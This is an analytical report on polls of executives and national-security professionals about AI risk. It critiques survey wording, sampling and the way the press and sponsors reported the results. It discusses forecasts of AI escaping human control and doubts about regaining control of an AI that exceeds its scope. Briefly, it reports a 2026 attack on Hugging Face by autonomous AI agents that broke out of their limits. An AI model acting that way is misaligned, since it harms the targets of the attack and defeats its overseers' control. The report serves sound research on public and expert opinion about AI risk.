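Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale management professor, surveyed guests at the Yale CEO Summit, held online on 12 June 2023. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) describes the summit as invitation-only. The summit was about AI, and participants included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, according to *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023). The published results cover five questions, which 119 chief executives answered.

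| What the chief executives judged | Answers |
|---|---|
| When AI has the potential to destroy humanity | Five years 8%, ten years 34%, never and "not worried" 58% |
| Whether the potential catastrophe of AI is overstated | Overstated 42%, not overstated 58% |
| Whether the potential opportunity of AI is overstated | Overstated 13%, not overstated 87% |
| The industry AI will transform most | Healthcare 48%, professional services and IT 35%, media and digital 11% |
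| The part of their own business AI could transform most | Customer service 31%, staffing and workforce 25% |

If all 119 respondents answered the first question, 50 of them (42%) saw the potential for destruction within ten years. Nine or ten of those 50 said five years, and 40 or 41 said ten. The other 69 chose "never", but the question had no option for a danger more than ten years away.

Press accounts disagree about the second question. Egan reported that 58% did not consider the catastrophe overstated, while Chief Executive reported that 42% said AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% said it could not. Egan's version is probably right because it came from results Yale shared, but the matching percentages are easy to mix up. The overlap of at least 16% between "never" and "not overstated" depends on Egan's figures. If Chief Executive's figures are right, the same 50 people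 could have given the more worried answer to both questions.

Yale doesn't seem to have published the questionnaire, which would settle the matter. An executive summary of the summit mainly covered the business uses of AI, regulation, transparency, jobs and human judgement. A week after the event, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) reported the answers on healthcare and customer service in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, but left out the question about AI destroying humanity. They also criticised "paralyzing societal alarmism", although Sonnenfeld had told Egan that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming".

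Sonnenfeld and Tian reported that 200 chief executives attended. If so, about 60% of them voted, and the share of all 200 who saw the potential for destruction within ten years could be from 25% to 66%. Chief Executive magazine counted more than 250 guests, including politicians, academics and people from entertainment. None of the published accounts explains how the organisers kept other guests from voting, or says whether the 119 voters include former chief executives, some of whom took part.

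No answer was published with the name of the executive who gave it. This helps because the head of a listed company might not want to tell investors that its main new technology could end humanity. But the 119 executives were still a selected audience.

Sonnenfeld also told Egan that business leaders fall into five camps, ranging from "euphoric true believers" to "alarmist activists". The categories are his own, and the published results don't show how many executives belong to each.

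### How "has the potential to" became "will"

Egan's article used the phrase "has the potential to destroy humanity" but opened by describing many top business leaders as "seriously worried". This overstates the answers, because someone can accept that a disaster is possible without worrying about it. Taylor's headline in Fortune reported the result as "almost half of CEOs fear", although the article itself kept the original wording.

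Other outlets replaced "has the potential to" with different wording. Futurism wrote that the executives believed AI "might" destroy humanity, and Chief Executive wrote that they "expected it might". Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* went furthest, turning a possibility into a near certainty in its title and opening sentence, though the next paragraph returned to "could".

Some news reports added new errors. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) reported a percentage as a number of people, and its subheading referred to a "vast majority" of chief executives. Business Today (2023) credited the survey to CNN and wrote that AI could "take over humanity in the next few years". Dubai Eye 103.8's *Top CEOs fear AI could pose a threat to humanity* made the unworried majority sound more cautious by changing "never" to "highly unlikely".

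At a Yale event in June 2023, 50 of the 119 chief executives who voted said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years. Gizmodo added a useful caution, missing from most other coverage, that it wasn't clear which leaders had responded.

### Later Yale polls

Sonnenfeld has kept polling executives at Yale events, but on other subjects. About 200 chief executives of large companies attended the June 2024 summit. Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation* reports that 85% favoured stronger government regulation of social media platforms and 96% thought Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, was obsolete. Everyone who voted supported the Kids Online Safety Act, but the article doesn't give the number of votes. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024), *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their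 sectors*, mainly reports what executives at the same summit said about using AI in their businesses.

Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), in *Dizzying deal delirium*, report that 60% of the chief executives the organisers polled in June 2025 did not believe that AI hype had led to overinvestment. They describe the other 40% as believing that a correction was imminent. That may overstate the result, since an executive can think companies have spent too much without expecting one soon.

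At a smaller Yale event in Washington that September, 70 executives answered questions about tariffs, the Federal Reserve and health care, according to Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025). Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* calls this "informal polling", a description that fits the whole series.

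These polls don't show whether executives have become more or less worried about extinction since 2023, because none of the published results repeats the question. A new poll could either keep the flawed wording, which would allow a comparison with 2023, or ask for a probability instead. Sonnenfeld could split the audience between the two versions, but with 120 voters each half would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even if the audience were a random sample of chief executives.

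### Risk to the firm

The large recurring surveys of 2025 and 2026 usually ask executives about threats to their own company or industry. A **risk to the firm** could reduce its profits, damage its reputation or put it out of business, while a **risk to society** could harm people in general. AI translation threatens translation agencies but benefits most of their customers. Mass unemployment caused by AI would harm society, but some firms would save on wages.

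The Conference Board, a nonprofit business membership group, and the Business Council, a forum for chief executives, survey the heads of large US companies every quarter. Albany CEO's *CEO Confidence Ticked Down to Further Below Neutral in Q4* (2025) reports that executives saw geopolitics and cyber risks as the top threats to their industries in autumn 2025, with AI close behind. The Conference Board's *US CEO Confidence* reports that "AI and new technology" moved into first place in February 2026, in a survey of 142 chief executives.

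CIO Dive, a trade news site, reports figures of 60% for AI, 59% for geopolitics and 56% for cyber risks. It describes the 60% as having ranked AI "the leading risk", but the figures total 175%, so respondents must have been able to name more than one risk. AI led geopolitics by one or two people. AI's share had risen seven points since the previous quarter, but two random samples of 142 could differ by up to about 12 points by chance.

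The survey category also includes other new technology, and the wording concerns the respondent's industry. CIO Dive describes AI risk as investing too little and falling behind rivals, or investing too much and earning a poor return. Neither involves AI escaping human control. The Conference Board's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that 56% of chief executives in the next quarter's survey expected AI to have only a moderate impact on their industry. Most respondents therefore expected no fundamental change, although AI ranked among the top threats.

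By then, cyber risks had overtaken AI, and nearly two-thirds of executives named them as a top risk. *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (Peck, 2026) reports on the latest survey, conducted with 131 chief executives between 21 September and 5 October 2026. Concerns about cybersecurity, AI and geopolitics had all risen significantly in three months, and 94% of respondents cited cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns. The two cybersecurity figures are not comparable, because the first is for risks to the industry and the second is for concerns about AI.

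The Conference Board's annual C-Suite Outlook has a broader sample. For the 2026 edition, it surveyed more than 1,700 executives in North America, Europe and Asia, including over 750 chief executives, according to Fox Business' *US CEOs fear economic uncertainty more than their global peers*. The leading economic worry was uncertainty among respondents in the United States and recession among respondents worldwide. Georgia CEO's *CEOs Start 2026 on Edge* (2026) reports that the most common top priority for AI was measuring return on investment, chosen by 33% of chief executives worldwide and 46% of those in the United States.

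The executive search firm Heidrick & Struggles surveyed 1,921 chief executives and board members for its *2026 CEO & Board Confidence Monitor* (2026). AI was one of the five most salient risks to organisations, and respondents had become more confident that their executive teams could deal with it. The second finding measures trust in management, and a director who thinks the company is well prepared for AI could still fear what AI will do to the world.

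### Risk to society

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting, asks about harm on a larger scale. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it surveyed people from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society between 12 August and 22 September 2025. Respondents estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 global risks over two years and over ten years. In a separate question, they selected risks for 2026.

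| Risk | Rank for 2026 | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |

AI rose further between the two-year and ten-year rankings than any other risk. This suggests that respondents expect most of the harm from AI to come later. But the rankings are relative, so AI could also have risen because respondents expect other problems to fade.

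AI ranks higher for 2026 than for the next two years, then high again over ten years. The danger itself is unlikely to follow that pattern, so the difference probably comes from the form of the questions. The World Economic Forum reports that 4% of respondents selected AI for 2026, and the low percentages suggest that each person could pick only one risk. An even split across 33 risks would have given each about 3%. A small group of very worried people could therefore have lifted AI into the top ten for 2026, while everyone else's low severity ratings kept it near the bottom of the two-year list.

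"Adverse outcomes of AI" is a broad category. The report's chapter on the subject covers labour markets, societies and global security, so a respondent who gave AI a high severity rating could have been thinking of lost jobs or of a war. Respondents also rated how severe the outcomes would be, not how likely they were. Because the sample mixes executives with academics and officials, the overall ranks can't be attributed to business leaders.

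### Surveys by firms that sell AI services

Many surveys of chief executives come from firms that also advise companies on AI. Their results can still be accurate, but the firms choose the topics, and they have more to gain from learning what clients plan to spend on AI than from asking whether anyone should build it. They may also recruit many of their respondents from companies they already know.

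KPMG, an audit, tax and advisory firm, found that nearly four in five US chief executives consider AI spending a top investment priority over the next three years, according to Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026). Peck reports that 89% of the US respondents expected to increase their headcount over the same period as AI created business opportunities. Chief executives were less optimistic in The Conference Board's February survey, in which 31% expected to employ more people within 12 months and 27% expected to employ fewer. Both results could be right, since many growing firms that don't hire within a year may do so within three. But if KPMG's question mentioned new business opportunities, the wording could have encouraged more optimistic answers.

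Sample size also varies widely. PwC, another large professional services firm, surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories in autumn 2025. Deloitte (2025) surveyed 69 for its autumn poll with Fortune magazine, so each answer counted for 1.4 percentage points. The research company Stagwell surveyed 100 American chief executives and found them "bullish" about AI's effect on the economy (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

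Consultancies do publish results that are unflattering to AI. In PwC's survey, only 12% of chief executives said that AI had both lowered costs and raised revenue. BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026) contrasts this with the 56% who attributed efficiency gains to AI a year earlier, and presents the drop as a sign that executives are reassessing their bets. But a company whose AI tools saved time without bringing in new revenue would count towards the 56% and not the 12%, so much of the apparent drop could come from the stricter test.

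Disappointing results can also be good for business, because companies that get little from AI may pay for advice. Fear can help sell AI products too. Fair Play Talks reports that in a Harris poll for Dataiku, which sells AI software, 80% of chief executives said their role would be at risk by the end of 2026 if their AI strategy failed. An obvious way to reduce that risk is to buy better AI software. The 80% figure measures worry about having too little success with AI, so it would be misleading in a list of figures on "AI risk".

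### Why worried executives keep investing

In the same survey, chief executives often report both serious concerns about AI and plans to spend more. Between late 2025 and February 2026, AI rose to the top of the Conference Board's list of industry risks, and the share of chief executives planning to increase overall capital spending went from 22% to 35%. In October 2026, most were keeping to their spending plans even though their confidence in the economy had fallen sharply.

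Investing in AI is the natural response to the risk that competitors will use it better. A company that fears cyberattacks can likewise spend more on defence, including defensive AI. Cyberattacks are also familiar to boards, their costs are known, and companies have staff whose job is to prevent them. An executive can therefore rank cyberattacks first without thinking that AI development should slow down.

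Executives may also believe that AI endangers society and still invest in it, because their own firm would bear only a small part of the harm. Suppose that adopting an AI system earns a firm $10 million and causes $50 million of harm, spread evenly over 1,000 firms. The firm's share of the harm is $50,000, so adopting the system is profitable. If all 1,000 firms adopt it, each gains $10 million but suffers $50 million in harm, a net loss of $40 million. A firm that held back alone would still lose money, because it would suffer its share of the harm caused by the other 999.

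Misinformation fits this pattern better than cyberattacks do. It can damage elections and public debate without much effect on a company's profits, so an executive can call it a grave problem and leave the AI budget unchanged. High spending on AI is therefore weak evidence that executives consider it safe for society. To find out whether they do, a pollster would have to ask separately about risks to the firm and risks to society, and then ask whether the executive would support rules that apply equally to all competitors.

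### Extinction questions since 2023

No survey of executives published since the Yale poll appears to have asked about human extinction. The World Economic Forum's ten-year question comes closest, but respondents could rate AI as a severe risk without having deaths in mind. As with polls of congressional aides, the organizations that commission these surveys probably have little use for an estimate of extinction risk. The Yale poll therefore provides the only published figure for executives, which is more than three years old and predates most of the AI systems their companies now use.

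## Surveying national-security professionals on catastrophic risk

The Institute for Security and Technology asked national-security professionals how likely AI is to escape human control, kill millions of people or end the human race. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who ran the survey, know of no earlier public data on how this group sees such risks. No pollster appears to have asked members of Congress or the House of Commons the same questions.

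The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer* takes its inspiration from the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge how likely the bomb was to ignite the atmosphere and whether that risk was low enough to go ahead. The project's page describes looking for a similar "Compton Constant" for AI, so the questionnaire covered both how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk society should accept.

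### Who answered

The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and received 111 completed questionnaires. The Future of Life Institute supported the project, and the Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions.

A response rate of 32% is ordinary for this group. In March 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 299 current and former national-security officials about the quality of US intelligence support, and 86 (29%) responded, according to The Cipher Brief.

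The respondents were senior and included former under secretaries, retired lieutenant generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. About 97 of them (87%) had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter of those for 20 years or more. Of those who had served in government, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President, 21% in the intelligence agencies and 17% in Congress or its support agencies.

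These percentages exclude respondents who had never worked in government. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported that nearly half of respondents had served in the Defense Department, but that figure is 47% of the 97 who had worked in government. This is about 46 people, or 41% of the whole sample.

The published breakdown also combines people now serving with people who have left. This matters because the main argument for surveying officials is that they act on their beliefs. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch event that many respondents were currently in government, but without a count, readers can't tell whether they answered differently from those who had left.

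Almost all respondents already worked on AI. Of those surveyed, 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% said their job involved analysing AI's risks and opportunities or developing strategies for them. The survey is therefore best read as a poll of AI policy specialists with national-security experience. National-security professionals who rarely think about AI, such as an infantry colonel or a Treasury sanctions officer, could give quite different answers.

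### The forecasts

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and ASI-like (artificial superintelligence) systems as significantly surpassing humans in all of them.

| Event | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-like systems emerge | Any year | Median best guess 2032; 80% expect them by 2035 |
| AGI-like systems lead to ASI-like ones | Any year, or never | Median best guess 2038; 20 people said never |
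| AI operates outside human control | Next ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| AI causes more than 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least 5%; 26% gave at least 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | Next 50 years | Most respondents gave less than 1% |

The researchers report that 81% expected superintelligence within ten years of AGI. If all 111 people answered, the 20 who said "never" were 18% of the sample, so the 81% probably excludes them. Including them would lower the share to about two-thirds.

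According to the institute's press release, the median respondent was 90% confident that AGI would arrive by 2040. That calculation leaves out 17 of the 19 respondents whose dates were out of order.

The researchers also note that the timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. The agreement is looser than this suggests, because one of the two forecasts they cite is for the first "weakly general" AI system, an easier standard than matching humans in every domain.

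Estimates of the likelihood of loss of control varied widely around the median. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so about a quarter of respondents thought loss of control was at least 75% likely and another quarter put it at 15% or less. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but that is true of perhaps one in four. If the group as a whole were confident, the median would be well above 50%.

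Respondents were also divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident that they would and 39% sceptical.

### How the forecasts fit together

The high estimates for loss of control can be squared with the much lower ones for 10 million deaths, but only on certain assumptions.

Someone who gave 33% for loss of control and 3% for the catastrophe must think that humanity would usually survive losing control without mass death, at least for a while. Even if every AI catastrophe came from a loss of control, only one loss of control in eleven (3 ÷ 33) would lead to 10 million deaths by 2050. The proportion would be lower if some of the 3% came from terrorists or hostile states misusing AI.

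That position is coherent if loss of control is gradual. In the threat rankings, 39% of respondents put humans slowly ceding agency to AI among their top three concerns. In the written comments, some described oversight weakening as people hand over tasks, lose skills and forget what they have delegated. All of this could happen without anyone dying, but that is hard to reconcile with the press release's description of humans having "no way to regain" control, unless respondents expected the AI to be fairly harmless.

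The example is hypothetical because the institute published only separate totals for each question, not how each respondent answered both. It has invited outside researchers to work with the data, and a table of each respondent's two answers would be one of the most useful things they could produce.

Extinction is far more extreme than 10 million deaths, so it makes sense that respondents thought it less likely, even over a longer period.

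A second survey from the same weeks offers a comparison for the catastrophe figures. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. However, the survey counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years.

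An event that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so anyone who assigns a 5% probability to 800 million deaths should assign at least 5% to 10 million. Most of the national-security respondents assigned less than 5% to 10 million deaths, so they seem no more alarmed than the AI experts, and possibly less. The comparison is rough because the experts made forecasts for specified speeds of progress, while the national-security respondents chose from ranges.

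The same panel's estimates depended strongly on the size of the event. The experts' median probability was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The phrase "experts fear an AI catastrophe" could therefore refer to any of these figures.

### The 61% headline

The Institute for Security and Technology led its publicity with a different result. Most of the experts thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of world leadership in AI (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026).

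The researchers got this figure by combining the forecast of 10 million deaths by 2050 with a question about how large a risk of catastrophe would be worth taking for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. In answer to that question, 35% set the limit below 1%, while 26% would accept a risk of 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

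Only 56 people gave a usable answer to both questions. The published percentages imply that 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk in a lower range. The result depends heavily on how one counts these groups.

| Way of counting | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above or in the same range as the limit | 34 of 56 | 61% |
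| Risk above the limit, plus half of the ties | 29.5 of 56 | 53% |
| Risk above the limit | 25 of 56 | 45% |
| Above or in the same range, including people who named no limit | 34 of about 83 | 41% |
| Above or in the same range, among all respondents | 34 of 111 | 31% |

Twenty-five people were above their limit and 22 were below it, a nearly even split that becomes a majority when the nine ties are included.

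Whether to count the ties depends on the exact question, which the report describes in two ways. According to the main text, respondents gave the highest risk that society should accept, so a tie could fall on either side of the limit. But one chart's caption refers to the probability at which pursuing AI leadership would be *unacceptable*. If respondents saw that wording, choosing the same range twice meant that they thought the risk had already reached an unacceptable level, and the ties should be counted in the headline figure.

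The 61% excludes the people who named no limit, who numbered about 27 if everyone answered the question. Some of them may think that no numerical limit would make sense, which is a considered opinion about the trade-off rather than a missing answer. Including all of them lowers the figure to about 41%.

The 31% in the last row is a minimum, because 55 of the 111 respondents gave no usable pair of answers. If all 55 thought the risk was at or above their limit, the share would be 80%, so the survey establishes only that the share among its respondents is between 31% and 80%.

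Even a random sample of 56 would leave the majority in doubt. The margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39/56) = 12.8 points

The range is therefore 48% to 74%. If a large population were split exactly in half, a random sample of this size would be at least this lopsided about one time in seven. The real sample wasn't random, and nonresponse adds more uncertainty.

The figure also doesn't measure how worried people are. A respondent who puts the risk at 2% but would tolerate less than 1% counts towards the 61%, while one who puts it at 15% and would tolerate 20% does not. And a respondent can find the risk unacceptable but still not want the United States to stop, for instance because they expect China to build the same systems anyway.

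Later descriptions overstated the result. According to an appendix heading, most experts placed the risk "above their own acceptable threshold", but only 45% did. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that, at the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described the catastrophe as one caused by humans losing control of AI. The question covered any AI-caused catastrophe, including one that people cause on purpose.

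Press coverage was more careful. DiMolfetta's headline referred to "dozens" of officials who saw at least a 10% chance of losing control, which is accurate and doesn't suggest that they represent a profession. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, led with slow responses and weak legal frameworks and did not mention the 61%.

### Misuse as the leading threat

When respondents ranked their top three AI threats to US national security, 72% included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation followed at 51%, then security flaws in AI systems and humans ceding agency to AI, both at 39%.

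The group's median estimate for loss of control was 33%, but it still worried most about what other people would do with AI. This gives some reassurance about the influence of the sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Respondents trying to please it would probably have ranked the loss of human agency higher. The reassurance is limited because "adversarial misuse" is a broad category and every respondent saw the options in the same order, which may have favored those near the top.

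A top-three ranking can also make a widely recognised danger look unimportant. While 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from public data, only 6% ranked this among their top three threats. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that a lack of technical expertise might explain the mismatch. A simpler explanation is that respondents could choose only three threats and thought three others were worse.

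Respondents most often cited slow response as a weakness in defending against AI threats (59%), followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%). In written answers, they complained that the government has too few technical experts and no independent means of testing AI systems, so it has to rely on what companies tell it. The researchers used language models to find themes in these comments, then read the full text themselves. They mostly attribute the themes to "many" or "several" people, so readers can seldom tell how common each one is.

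Asked where AI could help national security most, 78% of respondents named cybersecurity and defence, and 73% named intelligence analysis and early warning. Only 2% thought AI offered the military no significant opportunities.

### War and escalation

The question on military risk gave each option three points for every first-place ranking, two for every second and one for every third. AI speeding up military decisions beyond what human commanders can follow scored highest, and 62% of respondents put it in their top three. Fully autonomous lethal weapons came second, and adversaries' AI eroding US technological superiority came third.

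Of the respondents, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation with China and 7% expected it to reduce that risk. They agreed much less about AI's effect on conflict in general, with 32% unsure, 23% expecting new conflict between great powers, 19% expecting more frequent regional wars and 15% expecting no significant change.

Most respondents (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed. But international coordination ranked last for effectiveness among the proposed ways to reduce catastrophic risk, well behind testing AI models and building in technical safeguards. The report gives two figures for the share who rated testing effective, 79% and 74%, perhaps because one leaves out people who were unsure.

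The finding that the lack of international norms for military AI was respondents' greatest diplomatic concern may be partly an error, and it needs checking before anyone quotes it. Respondents scored several geopolitical risks from one to five. More than a third gave the lack of norms a five, but no one gave a five to any other risk. It is unlikely that more than 100 people would all avoid the top score on every other item, so the form may have offered or recorded that score incorrectly.

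### Red lines

Respondents could also choose which uses of AI to prohibit in order to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
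| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The nuclear results are the strongest in the survey. All but about four of the 111 respondents chose the first red line, and no plausible change in wording or counting method would remove the majority. If the 239 people who didn't respond had been evenly divided, about 65% of everyone invited would still have supported that red line.

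The 56% and 52% support for the last two red lines would not establish a majority in a wider population, because a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine points at these levels.

Only 56% wanted to prohibit lethal autonomy without human authorisation, even though autonomous lethal weapons were the second-highest military concern. An officer can fear such weapons and still not want the United States to give them up while its rivals build them. Support for banning mass surveillance may have been lower because the question presented bans as a way to prevent escalation. A respondent who objects to surveillance on civil-liberties grounds might not think a ban would serve that purpose, and so might leave the option unticked without approving of the practice.

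Both issues were also politically charged by the time the survey began. Earlier in 2026, contract negotiations between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had broken down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. People with careers in defence could have felt that choosing those two red lines meant taking a side in their own department's dispute. Hardly anyone had a comparable reason to avoid supporting human control of nuclear weapons.

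### The specialist sections

Respondents could also answer optional sections on their own fields. These results come from small, self-selected groups. Each respondent accounts for more than two percentage points in the nuclear and cybersecurity sections, which had 42 respondents each, and four points in the section on chemical and biological weapons, which had 25.

In the nuclear section, half of the respondents were concerned about integrating current and near-term AI into nuclear command, control and communications, while 21% were positive and 29% were neutral or had mixed views. Respondents mainly feared an accident. Wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations ranked among the top three risks for 62%, and the same share chose **automation bias** (trusting a machine's output too readily) under time pressure. Some respondents distinguished between traceable, rule-based software, which they might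 trust, and language models, which they thought nobody could check in the minutes before a launch decision.

Only 26% of the specialists supported leaving nuclear AI to informal norms alone, while 72% supported confidence-building measures, such as telling other countries how AI is used in nuclear systems. The specialists also saw a benefit in using AI to verify arms control treaties.

The cybersecurity section bears most directly on loss of control, because it covered whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. None of the 42 respondents was highly confident that operators could. About 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built. In discussing their main findings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 48% and the 26% as evidence that respondents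 lacked confidence, but leave out the 28% and the number of respondents.

The press release overstated another result from this section. It said 93% favoured "mandatory regulations", but that figure includes everyone who chose some kind of regulatory standard. Only the 26% who wanted federal requirements across all sectors chose an option that the report calls mandatory.

In the chemical and biological section, 52% thought that AI favours attackers and 12% that it favours defenders. One third (about eight people) thought that AI had already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons development, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. An adviser on the launch panel added these two figures together and said, incorrectly, that 70% thought the risk had already increased. Several specialists argued in their comments that designing a pathogen is much easier than growing, storing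 and spreading it.

### Respondents who reject the AGI frame

Some respondents objected to the questions. One wrote that AGI and ASI were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and another wrote that the military could improve its capabilities without having an opinion on when AGI will arrive. Others suspected AI companies of changing the definitions to attract investment. The researchers call this group a "vocal minority" but don't say how large it is.

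These objections could affect the forecasts. Typed answers were optional, so a respondent who considered AGI meaningless could skip the date, or could type a year they didn't believe in. If many sceptics skipped it, the median of 2032 mainly reflects the views of people who accept the concept. The number of people who gave no date would show how much this matters.

People who reject the term can still take the danger seriously. One sceptic commented that people were vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating its risks. Someone with that view could expect no superintelligence this century and still worry a good deal about an unreliable system in a missile-warning centre. In future surveys, researchers could ask when AI will have specific abilities, such as running a cyberattack from start to finish without human help. Sceptics could answer without accepting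 any theory of general intelligence.

### Eleven weeks in 2026

The survey was open from 30 April to 15 July. It began shortly after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. On 9 June the company launched Claude Mythos 5, and three days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to that model and a related one. The researchers acknowledge that people who answered in early May were reacting to different news from those who answered in July.

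The survey closed on 15 July, the day before the most relevant event. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the incidents would surely have influenced the results, and proposed treating the survey as a baseline.

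The direction of that influence isn't certain for every question. Estimates of loss of control would probably have risen, but estimates of 10 million deaths might hardly have changed, since the agents broke out of their limits and nobody died. Some respondents might even have been reassured that such failures can be discovered and stopped.

### The case for the sample

The researchers sought people with relevant expertise and don't claim that their respondents represent the profession. They note that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important issue, that all the respondents were based in the United States, that fixed answer options may have hidden finer distinctions, and that the number of answers varied by question.

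They justify the survey by its access to national-security professionals. Williams said the Forecasting Research Institute had found this group very difficult to reach in the past. A random sample isn't possible without a list, and a cold email would probably have brought in few former under secretaries. The sample works well for showing which arguments experienced people make, where they disagree and which proposals hardly anyone opposes. An official drafting a rule on nuclear command can learn a lot from 42 specialists who explain what could go wrong.

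The sample is much less suited to estimating how many people hold a view, which is what most of the publicity used it for. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that it demonstrates "just how concerned the national security community is", but it included only 111 people, nearly all of whom already worked on AI. Their concern may well be better informed than that of their colleagues, which is a reason to listen to their arguments, but it doesn't make their percentages representative of the community.

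The institute could learn more by surveying the same people again. It would need to have kept a confidential link between names and answers, and some respondents would drop out. But changes in the remaining respondents' answers could not come from recruiting different people, as they could with a new convenience sample. Repeating only the questions on loss of control, catastrophe and acceptable risk would take a few minutes and would show how much the summer's incidents changed the views of people who had already estimated the risk.

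## Survey experiments with military officers and foreign-policy specialists

In the national-security survey, 56% of respondents wanted to prohibit lethal autonomy without human authorisation, but the figure doesn't show why. They may have objected to machines killing people at all, doubted that the machines would hit the right target, or worried about who would answer for a mistake. Asking them for their reasons might not settle the question, because people are often poor judges of what sways them.

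A **survey experiment** randomly assigns respondents to see different versions of a question, so any difference in the answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. An ordinary poll can show that people who fear AI also oppose autonomous weapons, but not that one attitude causes the other.

### How a conjoint experiment works

The simplest experiments change one thing in a question, while a **conjoint experiment** changes many at once. The researcher lists the features that might matter, such as a weapon's accuracy, and gives each one several levels, such as moderate, substantial and maximum. A computer randomly picks a level for each feature and combines them into a description of an imaginary system. The respondent judges it, and the computer then generates another. In a choice conjoint, respondents see two systems side by side and pick one. In a rating conjoint, they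 score each system on a scale.

Suppose officers rate their trust in AI systems from 0 to 1, and the systems differ in only two ways. These are the average ratings, with invented numbers:

| | Few civilian deaths | Many civilian deaths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Full autonomy | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The last column shows **marginal means**, each the average rating of all systems that share one level of a feature. The **average marginal component effect** of full autonomy is the change in the average rating when a system goes from human control to full autonomy and the other features vary as before. Here it is the difference between the two means, 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15.

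Autonomy lowers trust by 0.10 when few civilians die and by 0.20 when many do, so the two features interact. The average effect of autonomy therefore depends on the mix of systems that respondents see. If three-quarters of the systems caused few deaths, the average effect would be 0.75 × (−0.10) + 0.25 × (−0.20), or −0.125, even though the officers' views had not changed.

Conjoint experiments suit small elite groups because each person gives many answers. They may also reduce the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer, since a respondent who gives a low rating to a system with nine features doesn't reveal which feature they disliked.

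### The war-college conjoint

Paul Lushenko, an assistant professor at the US Army War College, ran a rating-based conjoint experiment in October 2023 with officers studying there and at the Naval War College. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports the full results. *Trust but verify*, a companion article from the Modern War Institute, reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

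The officers imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. Each officer rated nine versions of it, from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". The versions differed in nine features:

- technical: the platform (ground, air or space), the purpose, the precision and the degree of autonomy
- operational: the number of civilian casualties, the number of soldiers saved and the contribution to the mission
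- oversight and competition: who regulated the technology, and which other country had adopted it

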